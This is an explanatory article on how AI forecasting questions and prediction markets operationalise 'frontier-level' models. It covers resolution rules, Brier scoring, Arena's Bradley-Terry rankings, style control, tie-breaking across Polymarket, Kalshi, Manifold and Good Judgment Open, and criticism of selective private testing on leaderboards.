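# How forecasting questions define "frontier-level" AI: leaderboard ranks, announcements, informal judgement and disputed resolutions

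## What a forecasting question has to settle before it can ask about the frontier

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding its answer. People put probabilities on the possible answers, or trade contracts whose price works as a probability, and later somebody applies the rules to decide the answer. Many of these questions are now about AI, such as which company will have the best model at the end of the month, how soon a rival will catch up, or when a model will first manage some task. A good number of them depend on the idea of a frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at the time. Whoever writes the rules has to replace that idea with something a person can look up, a step known as operationalisation.

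One forecasting question is whether there will be a frontier-level open model by 3 December 2026. "Open" here means open-weight, so anyone may download the model's trained parameters. The date comes from *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a post by Dborin on the blog of his company, Doubleword. The post is about the gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single score built from many tests. On that date, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the company Moonshot, 93 days behind closed models in reaching the same score.

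Whether the prediction came true depends on what "frontier" and "open source" mean. The headline of PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* suggests that it did. By RedMonk's (2026) definition it did not, because RedMonk reserves "frontier" for models that "push the frontier", and in May 2026 it counted all of those as closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader in September, and readers could disagree about whether that is close enough. The prediction could also fail on "open source", whatever the scores, because Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition requires.

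These people could all agree on the facts. The problem has also come up in practice. On the forecasting site Metaculus, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) posted nearly the same question, *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, for several years, and the part for 2026 closed without an answer.

A forecaster's estimate can depend heavily on how the question defines its terms. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, wondering what would count as an AI-created song, gave estimates from about 80% down to 5% depending on the judging criteria. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also caution that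 definitions don't explain all disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Even the best rules won't end disagreement among forecasters, but they can ensure that everyone is answering the same question.

### The parts of a question

A modest example is Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an open-source model that ranks in the top 35* (2025). The full headline also names the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and a deadline, "before October 2025". Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. The page's address has looser wording, "a powerful open source AI model", so "powerful" was replaced at some point with "top 35".

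A forecasting question's resolution criteria appear below its headline and are the written rules for what counts as each answer. Metaculus describes them as "akin to a legal contract" and resolves by their text wherever it can, ignoring the background material on the same page if the two conflict. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket get similar advice that the title describes the question and the rules determine how it resolves. Reviewers using Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* have to check that the headline is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria. This check is hard to pass for questions about frontier AI, because almost anything observable is narrower than what a reader takes "frontier" to mean.

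The criteria usually name a resolution source, the page or body whose figures decide the question. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend numbers that a reliable public source publishes regularly, with a fallback in case it stops. Metaculus also turns down questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless the subject is important enough. That probably explains some of the appeal of leaderboards, since reading a rank off a public page takes a minute and finding out whether a model is really as good as its rivals could take weeks.

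The resolver is the person, company, panel or vote that then applies the rules. The resolver also needs a check time. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes questions about how things stand "as of" a date from questions about whether an event happens "before" it. An open model that tops a leaderboard for one week in June satisfies "before 31 December", but not "as of 31 December" if a closed model has retaken first place by then. The last day for forecasts may be different from the check date. In the OpenAI example, forecasting closed on 1 October 2025, and Metaculus scheduled the resolution for 15 October.

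Finally, a question must define its possible answers, which may be yes or no, a number, a date, or one name from a list. Most platforms can also resolve a question without choosing any of these answers. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question is unclear. Neither outcome affects anyone's score.

As an overall check, the Metaculus guidelines borrow a test from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. The test is whether a clairvoyant who saw the whole future could say definitely whether the question's criteria were met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, and the guidelines suggest splitting it into questions about GDP rank, reserve currency and public debt. "Will there be a frontier-level open model?" fails for the same reason, because a clairvoyant who saw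 every model and every score would still need to know what "frontier-level" meant.

GJ Open's staff deliberately write some questions loosely because they think a question tied to one or two well-defined scenarios can miss the event people cared about if it happens another way. For example, an open model could transform the industry without ever entering Arena's top 35.

### The platforms, and how they keep score

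Five platforms matter most here, and they differ in what forecasters stake and in who resolves.

- Metaculus has no trading: it collects probabilities, combines them into a median that favours recent forecasts, and leaves resolution to its own administrators, or for some important questions to a named council.
- Good Judgment Open, or GJ Open, also collects probabilities without stakes, and its staff resolve, generally from credible press reports.
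- On Manifold people bet play money called mana, and according to Manifold's *FAQ* whoever created a market resolves it and may use personal judgement, though moderators can overturn the result.
- Polymarket runs on real money, with a winning token worth $1, and anyone who posts a bond may propose the outcome, which stands unless somebody disputes it.
- Kalshi is a real-money exchange that determines outcomes itself, as Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains, from each contract's terms and the source named there.

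On prediction markets, the price serves as a forecast. If a share that pays $1 if the question resolves Yes trades at 70 cents, traders are in effect giving Yes about a 70% chance.

Forecasters judge such probabilities first by their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen, or strictly, how often the resolver declares that they happened. Someone who says 70% on ten questions is perfectly calibrated at 70% if seven resolve Yes. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, a squared error. GJ Open adds the squared errors for both answers, so a 70% forecast of Yes scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 if the question resolves Yes and 0.98 if it resolves No. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible.

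Over the ten questions, our forecaster's average score is (7 × 0.18 + 3 × 0.98) / 10 = 0.42, a little better than the 0.50 from forecasting 50% every time. If a stricter reading of the same events turned two of the seven Yeses into Noes, the average would become 0.58, and a careful forecaster would score worse than someone who always said 50%.

A simpler alternative to squaring the error is to award points equal to the probability given to the right answer. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers that rule and rejects it as not "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by misstating their beliefs. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect 0.58 points for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, which squares the error, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.60.

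Published scores can be on different scales, because many people count only one of the two squared terms, which halves every score for a yes/no question. On that smaller scale, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reported a score of .217 for 743 of its own predictions, compared with .250 for chance. It found that it was reasonably well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when it was 90% sure or more. The score also rewards distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, which a forecaster who always gives the long-run average doesn't do, even if perfectly calibrated. Open Philanthropy saw more room for improvement in making that distinction than in calibration.

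### Why "frontier" is harder than most words

Even ordinary words can make a forecast hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat that needed an arbiter because the meanings of "regularly sell" and "restaurant" were unclear. Restaurants changed little between 2016 and 2021, but the frontier is whatever the best models are at the time, so it changes with every major release.

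The research group Epoch AI tracks the pace of AI progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If a question writer sets the bar at today's best score and the trend holds, the bar will be three and a half points below the frontier after three months. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open and closed models since January 2026 at 8 points, or four months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

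A model's distance from the frontier can also be measured in points or in months, and the two measures leave different impressions. In June 2026 *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The leading closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 could therefore fairly be described as either a few months or nine points behind.

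A forecasting question also has to specify which capability it measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models four months behind in general capability, 6–7 months behind in cyber tasks, and about seven months behind in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The order can even reverse in finance, where PYMNTS reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. These figures come from different tests in different months, so differences of a few weeks between them mean little. But a question with the threshold "within five months of the leader" could well resolve Yes on the general index and No on cyber tasks.

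The writer also can't rely on one good set of tests indefinitely. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is the product of a particular era, and that it is a mistake to measure old and new models on a single set. The writer of a long-running question has the same problem with future models, because the tests chosen in 2026 have to separate good models from mediocre ones in 2028.

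### Near the best, or able to do a particular thing

Much of the confusion comes from treating two kinds of question as one. A relative question is whether a model is near the best of its day, and an absolute question is whether any model can do a fixed task.

Absolute questions may have the better record, or at least the best single example of success. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the first edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most other early forecasts were about machine intelligence in general, for which no measure existed, and did badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the vagueness of the target may be the reason.

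An absolute question can look like a relative one when its threshold is a famous model. *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* fixed the comparison to one version of GPT-4, though it sounds like a question about the frontier. OpenAI released o1, a stronger model, that same year, so an open model could have beaten GPT-4 in December 2024 and still been well short of the frontier. Under a relative question, by contrast, open models could become "frontier-level" without improving, just because the leaders stopped improving.

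The right version of the question depends on what the answer is for. Anyone worried about what an attacker could do with a downloaded model needs the absolute version, because the danger doesn't shrink when a better closed model comes out. An investor who wants to know whether companies selling closed models can keep charging a premium needs the relative version.

Question writers define either version in five ways, often combining two or more. In the table, the examples for benchmark score and public announcement are invented, and the others follow real questions. The example for distance from the leader follows *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, whose criteria compare the release date of the best open model with that of the earliest closed model to match it.

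| Kind of definition | What the resolver checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard rank | A model's place on a named ranking | OpenAI releases an open model that ranks in Arena's top 35 |
| Benchmark score | A result on a named test | An open model scores 90% on a named coding test |
| Distance from the leader | A gap in time, points or computing power | The delay between the best closed model and its open match |
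| Public announcement | A statement or release by a named company | A company releases open weights and calls the model its most capable |
| Informal judgement | Somebody's overall impression, or a consensus | Researchers agree that an open model is better than GPT-4 |

The GPT-4 question combined two of these. It required both a consensus of researchers and a better result on "at least X" major benchmarks, with a note that the author would specify X later.

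Even a finished rule includes a chosen threshold, which can decide the answer. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026, closed models held the first four places on the Artificial Analysis index and open models held the next four. An open model would therefore have counted as frontier-level under a "top five" rule but not under a "top three" rule. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leader. By that count, the question about 3 December resolves Yes if "frontier-level" means within 100 days of the leader, and No if it means within 90.

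## How a leaderboard rank is turned into a winner

A leaderboard rank seems the most mechanical of these definitions, because the resolver only has to read the name at the top of a page. A lot of money can depend on that name. Polymarket's market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of December 2025 drew about $36 million in trading volume, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). The market paid out on Google, whose model ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard.

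A statistical model and a ranking rule turn Arena visitors' votes into a leaderboard, and each contract's terms determine how the leaderboard decides who gets paid. Two contracts that use the same leaderboard on the same day can therefore pay different people.

### From votes to scores

Visitors to Arena type their own prompts, compare answers from two models, and see the models' names only after voting, according to Contrary Research. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

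Arena does not count every vote. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two filters that Arena strengthened in July 2025. One removes around 10% of votes by limiting how often the same popular prompt can count. The other removes less than 4% by discarding conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

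Arena can't simply rank models by the percentage of battles they win, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too strong. It uses a Bradley-Terry model instead, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests, and Arena has published the code. Each model gets a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

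A model with a 10-point lead over another should win 51.4% of the votes between them. With a 100-point lead it should win 64.0%, and with a 400-point lead, ten votes for every one it loses.

The program calculates scores from the votes. If A and B were the only models and A won 60% of their battles, the gap between their scores would be 400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4), or about 70 points. Suppose B also wins 60% of its battles against a third model, C. The Bradley-Terry model puts A 141 points above C and predicts that A will win 69% of their battles, even if the two have never been matched. With many models, no set of scores fits every pair's results exactly, so the program finds the scores that make the votes most likely.

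Since July 2025, Arena has adjusted this calculation by giving a battle less weight the more often its two models are paired, because new and retired models have fewer votes than established ones. In May 2026 it started to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. Arena found that people in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat had an advantage. It added a term to the formula for each bias to keep it out of the scores.

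### From scores to ranks

Arena estimates each score from a limited number of votes, so it publishes a 95% confidence interval around the score, which narrows as the model collects votes. Until late 2025, the rank column took these intervals into account and was called Rank (UB), for "upper bound". LLMArena defined a model's Rank (UB) as one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it. One model is statistically better than another only if the bottom of its interval is above the top of the other's.

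Several models could therefore share first place. The July 2025 reweighting widened the intervals, and Arena warned at the time that there would be more ties.

The rank column no longer has ties. In a post that LMArena dates to 14 November 2025, Arena announced that every model would get a unique "raw rank", which is its place in order of score. Next to it is a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst place the model could hold, given all the models' score intervals. The best place has the same formula as the old Rank (UB), so a resolver can still apply a contract that mentions Rank (UB) by reading that number.

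For first place, the rule "Rank (UB), then highest score" always gives the same winner as "highest score" alone. No model can be statistically better than the top scorer, so the top scorer is always first or joint first on Rank (UB), and the tiebreak selects it from any tie. Confidence intervals affect who wins only if a contract settles ties another way, such as by paying nobody.

They matter more for questions about lower places. A model's Rank (UB) can be much better than its raw rank but never worse, because every statistically better model also has a higher score. A condition like the top 35 in the question about OpenAI's open model is easier to meet under Rank (UB) than under Arena's current rank column.

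### Style control

An answer can win votes because it is long or has attractive formatting. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Arena, introduced an adjustment for this called style control. For each battle it compares features of the two answers, such as their length and the number of headings, by dividing the difference between them by their sum. A 600-word answer against a 400-word answer gets (600 − 400) / (600 + 400) = 0.2 for length, before a final rescaling. The program then estimates the strength of every model and the effect of every feature together:

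log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + (effect of length × difference in length) + (the same for each other feature)

If long answers win more often than the models' strengths would explain, the length term accounts for the extra wins, so they don't raise the long-winded model's adjusted score. This score estimates how the model would do against answers in the same style as its own.

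Arena reported that when it first applied style control, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to joint first. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from early 2025 lists the two rankings side by side, with xAI's Grok 3 preview joint first by Rank (UB) and third with style control.

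Style control was still an alternative ranking then. It later became the default, probably before mid-July 2025, because Arena's changelog starts then and doesn't record the switch. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced that the search leaderboard would go back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by default because style seemed to work differently there. This implies that style control was already the default elsewhere.

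The table that Arena showed first was now different from the one many contracts used. A trader who bought Grok because it was joint first could return to the same page later and find it in third place, with no change in the votes. Contracts now usually state the style control setting, and Robinhood's *Top AI this week*, the page for a weekly Kalshi contract, reminds traders to tick "Remove Style Control" when they check the source. Polymarket has listed separate markets with style control on and off.

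### What the contracts say

Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reproduces a 2025 Polymarket contract in which the company with the highest Arena score wins, with style control off. A tie for first goes to the company whose name comes first alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* has the same rules, but with style control on.

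Polymarket changed the order of its criteria in spring 2026. A contract for 17 April on Accrue still used the score first, while one for 1 May, in Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1*, used the rank column first and then the score, including decimals that the leaderboard doesn't display. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* uses the newer version. Arena had by then stopped giving two models the same rank, so the rule for models "tied on rank" rarely matters. In practice, ties in the displayed score are now settled by hidden decimals instead of alphabetical order.

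Kalshi has treated ties in two ways. In the contract covered by Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, every answer resolves to No if two models are tied under Rank (UB). The weekly contract for 23 May 2026 breaks ties by higher Arena score, then by more votes, then by earlier release. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms for contracts on individual models, uses the same tiebreaks in the same order.

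Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) asked about the ranking on 14 November 2025. It also used Rank (UB) first, and broke ties by score and then by number of votes. The question opened before style control became the default, and its rules don't mention the setting. It closed on the day Arena posted about the new ranks, but the new method can't have changed the winner, because both methods put the highest score first.

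On Manifold, *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* copied Kalshi's year-end rules, except that tied answers would get 50% each. When a trader asked in the comments what would happen if Kalshi kept its no-ties rule, the creator confirmed that a tie would be split.

| Contract | Style control | First place goes to | If there is a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, October 2025 | Off | Highest score | Alphabetical order |
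| Polymarket, December 2025 | On | Highest score | Alphabetical order |
| Polymarket, end of 2026 | Off | Best rank | Exact score, then alphabetical order |
| Kalshi, end of 2025 | Off | Best Rank (UB) | Every answer resolves to No |
| Kalshi, weekly, May 2026 | Off | Best Rank (UB) | Score, then votes, then earlier release |
| Good Judgment Open, November 2025 | Not stated | Best Rank (UB) | Score, then votes |
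| Manifold, end of 2025 | As on Kalshi | As on Kalshi | 50% for each tied answer |

Polymarket has continued to list markets with style control on. One of these, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* (2026), breaks ties by exact score and then by alphabetical order, as does the version with style control off.

Markets also differ in whether people bet on a company or a model. A Polymarket share in Google pays if any eligible Google model is first, while a Kalshi contract on Gemini 4 Carbon pays only if that model is first. Kalshi also doesn't list every model that might win. DeFi Rate's monthly results show that in July, September and October 2026, every model Kalshi listed settled No because the winner wasn't on the list. The July contracts had a volume of about $1.7 million. Polymarket's markets on individual models avoid this problem by including an "Other"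 answer for any unlisted model, as Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* shows.

### The same table under different rules

On 30 November 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) published Arena's text table for the week to 29 November. The first three columns below come from that table, and the last two are calculated from its intervals.

| Model | Company | Score | Interval | Rank (UB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
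| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ±10 | 1517–1537 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ±5 | 1515–1525 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1512 ±8 | 1504–1520 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 1506–1518 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 1501–1513 | 3 |

Muse Wonder is joint first because its interval reaches 1518 and no other model's interval starts above that. Carbon's starts at 1517. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches only 1513, so Carbon and Argon are both statistically better. A model's rank is one plus the number of statistically better models, which makes Claude Opus 5.5 third even though four models are joint first. The gap between table position and Rank (UB) is larger further down. Claude Opus 4.7, at 1501 ±4, is tenth in the table but fourth by Rank (UB), so it would count as "top five" only if the question used Rank (UB).

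Google wins alone under either of Polymarket's rules, because Carbon has the highest score. Google also wins under Kalshi's weekly rules and Good Judgment Open's, where the score breaks the four-way tie. Under the Manifold rule, Google and Meta each get 50%, because the listed answers are companies. That rule was written for two tied models, and a creator who divided the result by model would have to give Google 75%.

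Under Kalshi's year-end rule, nobody wins on a table like this one. Robinhood's page listed a Gemini contract at 88 cents, and its owner would lose all 88 cents even though Google had the three highest-placed models. The result might be the same without Meta, since the rule refers to "two models" being tied and Carbon and Argon are both Google's. Kalshi had dealt with ties within one company in March 2024, when two versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus shared first place. Under its clarification, quoted in the Manifold market, a tie within one company would still count as a win for that company, but a tie between GPT-4 and Claude 3 would resolve both OpenAI and Anthropic to No.

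Meta's share of first place is fragile. If Carbon's margin of error shrank from 10 points to 8, its interval would start at 1519, and Muse Wonder would drop out of the tie without any change in the scores. Carbon had 4,255 votes. Gemini 4 Neon already had a margin of 8 points with 5,611, so about 1,400 more votes might narrow Carbon's margin enough. A no-ties contract could then switch from paying nobody to paying Google only because more people had voted.

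Rank (UB) also produces ties easily, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically clear. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error for the difference between Carbon and Muse Wonder is √(10² + 6²), or about 11.7 points, and the actual difference is 15. By that test, Carbon is better than both Muse Wonder and Neon, and the only tie left at the top is between two Google models. Google would then win even under the no-ties rule, if Kalshi's clarification applied.

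Arena now defines ties differently. In its post on the new ranks, it counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Carbon's spread in this table runs from first to fourth, and all nine models below it have a best possible place of fourth or better. Carbon is therefore tied with the rest of the top ten, including Claude Opus 5.5, which it clearly beats under the interval rule. A contract that used "tied" without naming a column would leave its resolver unsure which rule to apply.

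The lower tiebreaks can also matter. Suppose Google had withdrawn Carbon and Argon just before the check. Google's Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder would then tie for the lead with a displayed score of 1512. Polymarket's 2025 rule would pick Google, which comes before Meta alphabetically. Its 2026 rule would also pick Google, since Arena lists Neon above Muse Wonder, presumably because Neon's score is higher when decimals are included. Kalshi's terms don't mention decimals. If Kalshi treated the scores as equal, it would compare vote counts next, and Meta would win by 17,102 to 5,611. Meta would also win under Good Judgment Open's rules.

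Only the contracts that specify style control on would be resolved using this table. IT之家 doesn't mention the setting, but the scores fit Arena's default view, which has style control on. On 24 November DeFi Rate reported higher scores for the same Google models: 1539 for Carbon, 1528 for Argon and 1523 for Neon. This is probably because DeFi Rate was following markets that use the table without style control, although the dates also differ by a few days. Carbon leads Argon by 11 points in DeFi Rate's figures and by 7 in IT之家's. Google is ahead in both, but whether Meta ties for first with style control off depends on Muse Wonder's score and interval in that table.

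All these differences concern small gaps in score. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon means it should win 51% of their battles. Even the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, 27th in the table, should win about 44% of its battles against Carbon.

The choice of leaderboard matters more than any tiebreak. In the same week, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's leaderboards for front-end programming and for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), while OpenAI led the one for image generation. These contracts define the "best AI model" as the one ranked first on the text leaderboard, where OpenAI had no model in the top ten.

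### When the resolver looks

Platforms check the leaderboard at different times. For 31 December 2026, Kalshi checks at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon. Good Judgment Open chose about 5 p.m. for its 2025 question. If Arena added a new leader at 11 a.m. on 31 December 2026, Kalshi would pay those who bet on the old leader and Polymarket those who bet on the new one. Kalshi's terms exclude any revision made after the contract expires. If Arena is offline at noon, Polymarket waits and uses the first check after the site is back.

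A model also has to be on the right board by then. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) limits the leaderboard to generally available models, and even those can take a while to appear. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined Arena's web development board on the 5th and the text board on the 11th. If a month had ended between those dates, a trader who was right about the model could still have lost because it was not yet on the text board. Polymarket's rules for December 2026 also exclude models labelled "AutoEval".

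Other contracts pay if a company is first at any time before a date. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, an older set of terms, pays if an organisation has the top-ranked model on any day before the deadline. Kalshi checks once a day, at 10 a.m., and a tie with another organisation doesn't count. A Polymarket contract for 2025 on Accrue also covered any time before the deadline, but it used the score, a tie for the top score was enough, and it wasn't limited to one check a day. A company that took the lead at 11 a.m. and lost it at 9 a.m. the next day would have met Polymarket's rule but not Kalshi's.

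If the other rules are the same, the any-time version is always at least as likely to resolve Yes as the fixed-date version, because a company that leads at the deadline has led at some time. It can be far more likely. If a company had a 10% chance of being first at the end of each month, and the months were independent, its chance of being first at the end of at least one month in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, compared with 10% for December alone. Real months are far from independent, because a strong model tends to stay first for a while, so the true difference would be smaller.

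A question about which company will be first at any time during a period can also have several winners. In Polymarket's monthly results, Google was first at the end of January 2026, Anthropic from February to September, and Google again in October. Under the same rules, a contract on who would be first at any time in 2026 would have paid out on both companies by November. The year-end contract, still open in November, can pay out on only one of them.

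## Why the top-ranked model may not be the most capable

Most "best AI model" contracts are resolved using Arena's text leaderboard, which has a narrower question as its heading, "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" (Arena, 2026). On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on it, and OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen. Yet in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 167 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the highest score at the time. Both results can be right, because votes on chat answers and benchmark scores measure different things.

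### What the votes measure

An Arena vote records which answer a visitor preferred, usually on a prompt that doesn't need an expert. In November 2025, Arena classed about a third of prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level. A model that won 70% of its battles on expert prompts and half of the rest would lead by 147 points on expert prompts alone. Over all prompts, it would win 51.1% of its battles and lead by about 8 points, roughly Carbon's lead over the second-placed model.

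The mix of prompts also changes. The converted chats that Arena began to count in May 2026 had longer queries, harder prompts and more coding, so a June score reflects slightly different work from an April score.

Voters can only reward what they notice, and style control doesn't correct for a confident tone or a hidden mistake. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on analytical quality in a test of long office tasks but did worse on presentation, where GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models. On another test, Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one, fell from 92% to 51%. A voter who doesn't know the answer can't reward that improvement and may prefer an invented answer to "I don't know".

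A chat battle is also a poor test of how well an agent handles a long task. Arena opened its separate leaderboard for agents in June 2026. Besides votes, that leaderboard relies on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the files a model produces, ask it to try again or express disapproval.

The top-ranked model can also depend on who votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranked 28 models with voters weighted to match US and UK census data, and found that preferences differed significantly between demographic groups. In an undated copy of another human-preference ranking, by the data company Scale AI, Gemini 3 Flash and the chat version of GPT-5.2 tied for first, and Gemini 3 Pro was joint third. Gemini 3 Pro was first in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, which covered the same generation of models.

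### The leaders on other measures

The figures below are all from autumn 2026, though not from the same day.

| Measure | Date | Leader | Best OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text | 22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Outside the top 15 |
| Arena web development | 23–29 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 1822 | GPT-6 Astra, sixth, 1764 |
| Arena agents | 23–29 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 27.4% | GPT-6 Astra, sixth, 14.6% |
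| Artificial Analysis index | 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | September | GPT-6 Astra, 167 | GPT-6 Astra, 167 |

The web development and agent scores come from IT之家. Google itself reported Carbon's score of 59, which appears in PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Astra's score of 57 comes from a slightly later copy of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, which already recommends the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis had announced that GPT-6.2 Astra put OpenAI second on the index.

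A market on which company had the best AI model could therefore have paid out on Google, Anthropic or OpenAI that autumn, depending on which source it used. The evidence for OpenAI is the oldest of the three, because Epoch AI's figure dates from September, before Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Small leads on an index are also uncertain. For example, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 mini a score of 149, with an interval from 146 to 155.

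OpenAI does well on several narrower tests. In September, ARC Prize, which tests models on abstract puzzles, listed GPT-6 at 95.0% on the second version of its test, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 93.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.0%. Astra also led Artificial Analysis's test of business workflows with 69%, two points ahead of Grok 4.6. But Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI on both of Arena's boards for practical work, so chat voters aren't overlooking a model that is best at everything. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Claude Fable 5.2 should win 58% of its web development battles against Astra.

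OpenAI's low place on the text board is also fairly recent. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a copy of the board from 8 April, lists GPT-5.4 High sixth and the chat version of GPT-5.2 eighth.

Comparing models from one company helps show what voters reward. On Arena's November board, ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 is 101st, ahead of two later models, GPT-5.2 High (108th) and GPT-5 High (113th). Claude Opus 4.6 is seventh, while IT之家 puts the later Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic promoted for agentic programming and multi-step reasoning, at 30th. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably improving skills that people rarely test in a chat, rather than making their models less capable.

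Leaderboards for practical work can also have flawed scoring. Until the end of September 2026, one part of Arena's agent score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena then changed the calculation to cover every turn it could judge.

### Choosing the best of many tries

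Arena ranks models by what people like, but the ranking may also favour companies with more access to Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that people were using its scores to judge investments worth billions of dollars, so companies had good reason to try to raise their rank.

The main evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected about 5,800 battles in early 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity, to find models that companies were testing in secret. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that had submitted models to Arena and thought Arena was showing them too rarely.

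Singh and colleagues found that a company could test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names and publish only the score of the one it chose. In March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions, or 43 including those on Arena's leaderboard for images. The researchers found 10 versions from Google and none from academic labs.

A company gains from this because it can pick the highest of several uncertain scores. If N versions are equally good, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of σ, the highest score will on average be too high by

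expected excess = c × σ

where c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of testing multiple versions of a model. They reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread between versions, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also objects that the simulation didn't use the Bradley-Terry model.

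Arena's published margins of error support the lower figure for identical versions. Carbon's margin of 10 points implies a σ of about 5, so the best of 27 identical versions would score about 10 points too high. That is still more than Carbon's lead over the second-placed model, and enough to decide a market. The gain should fade as people vote on the released model.

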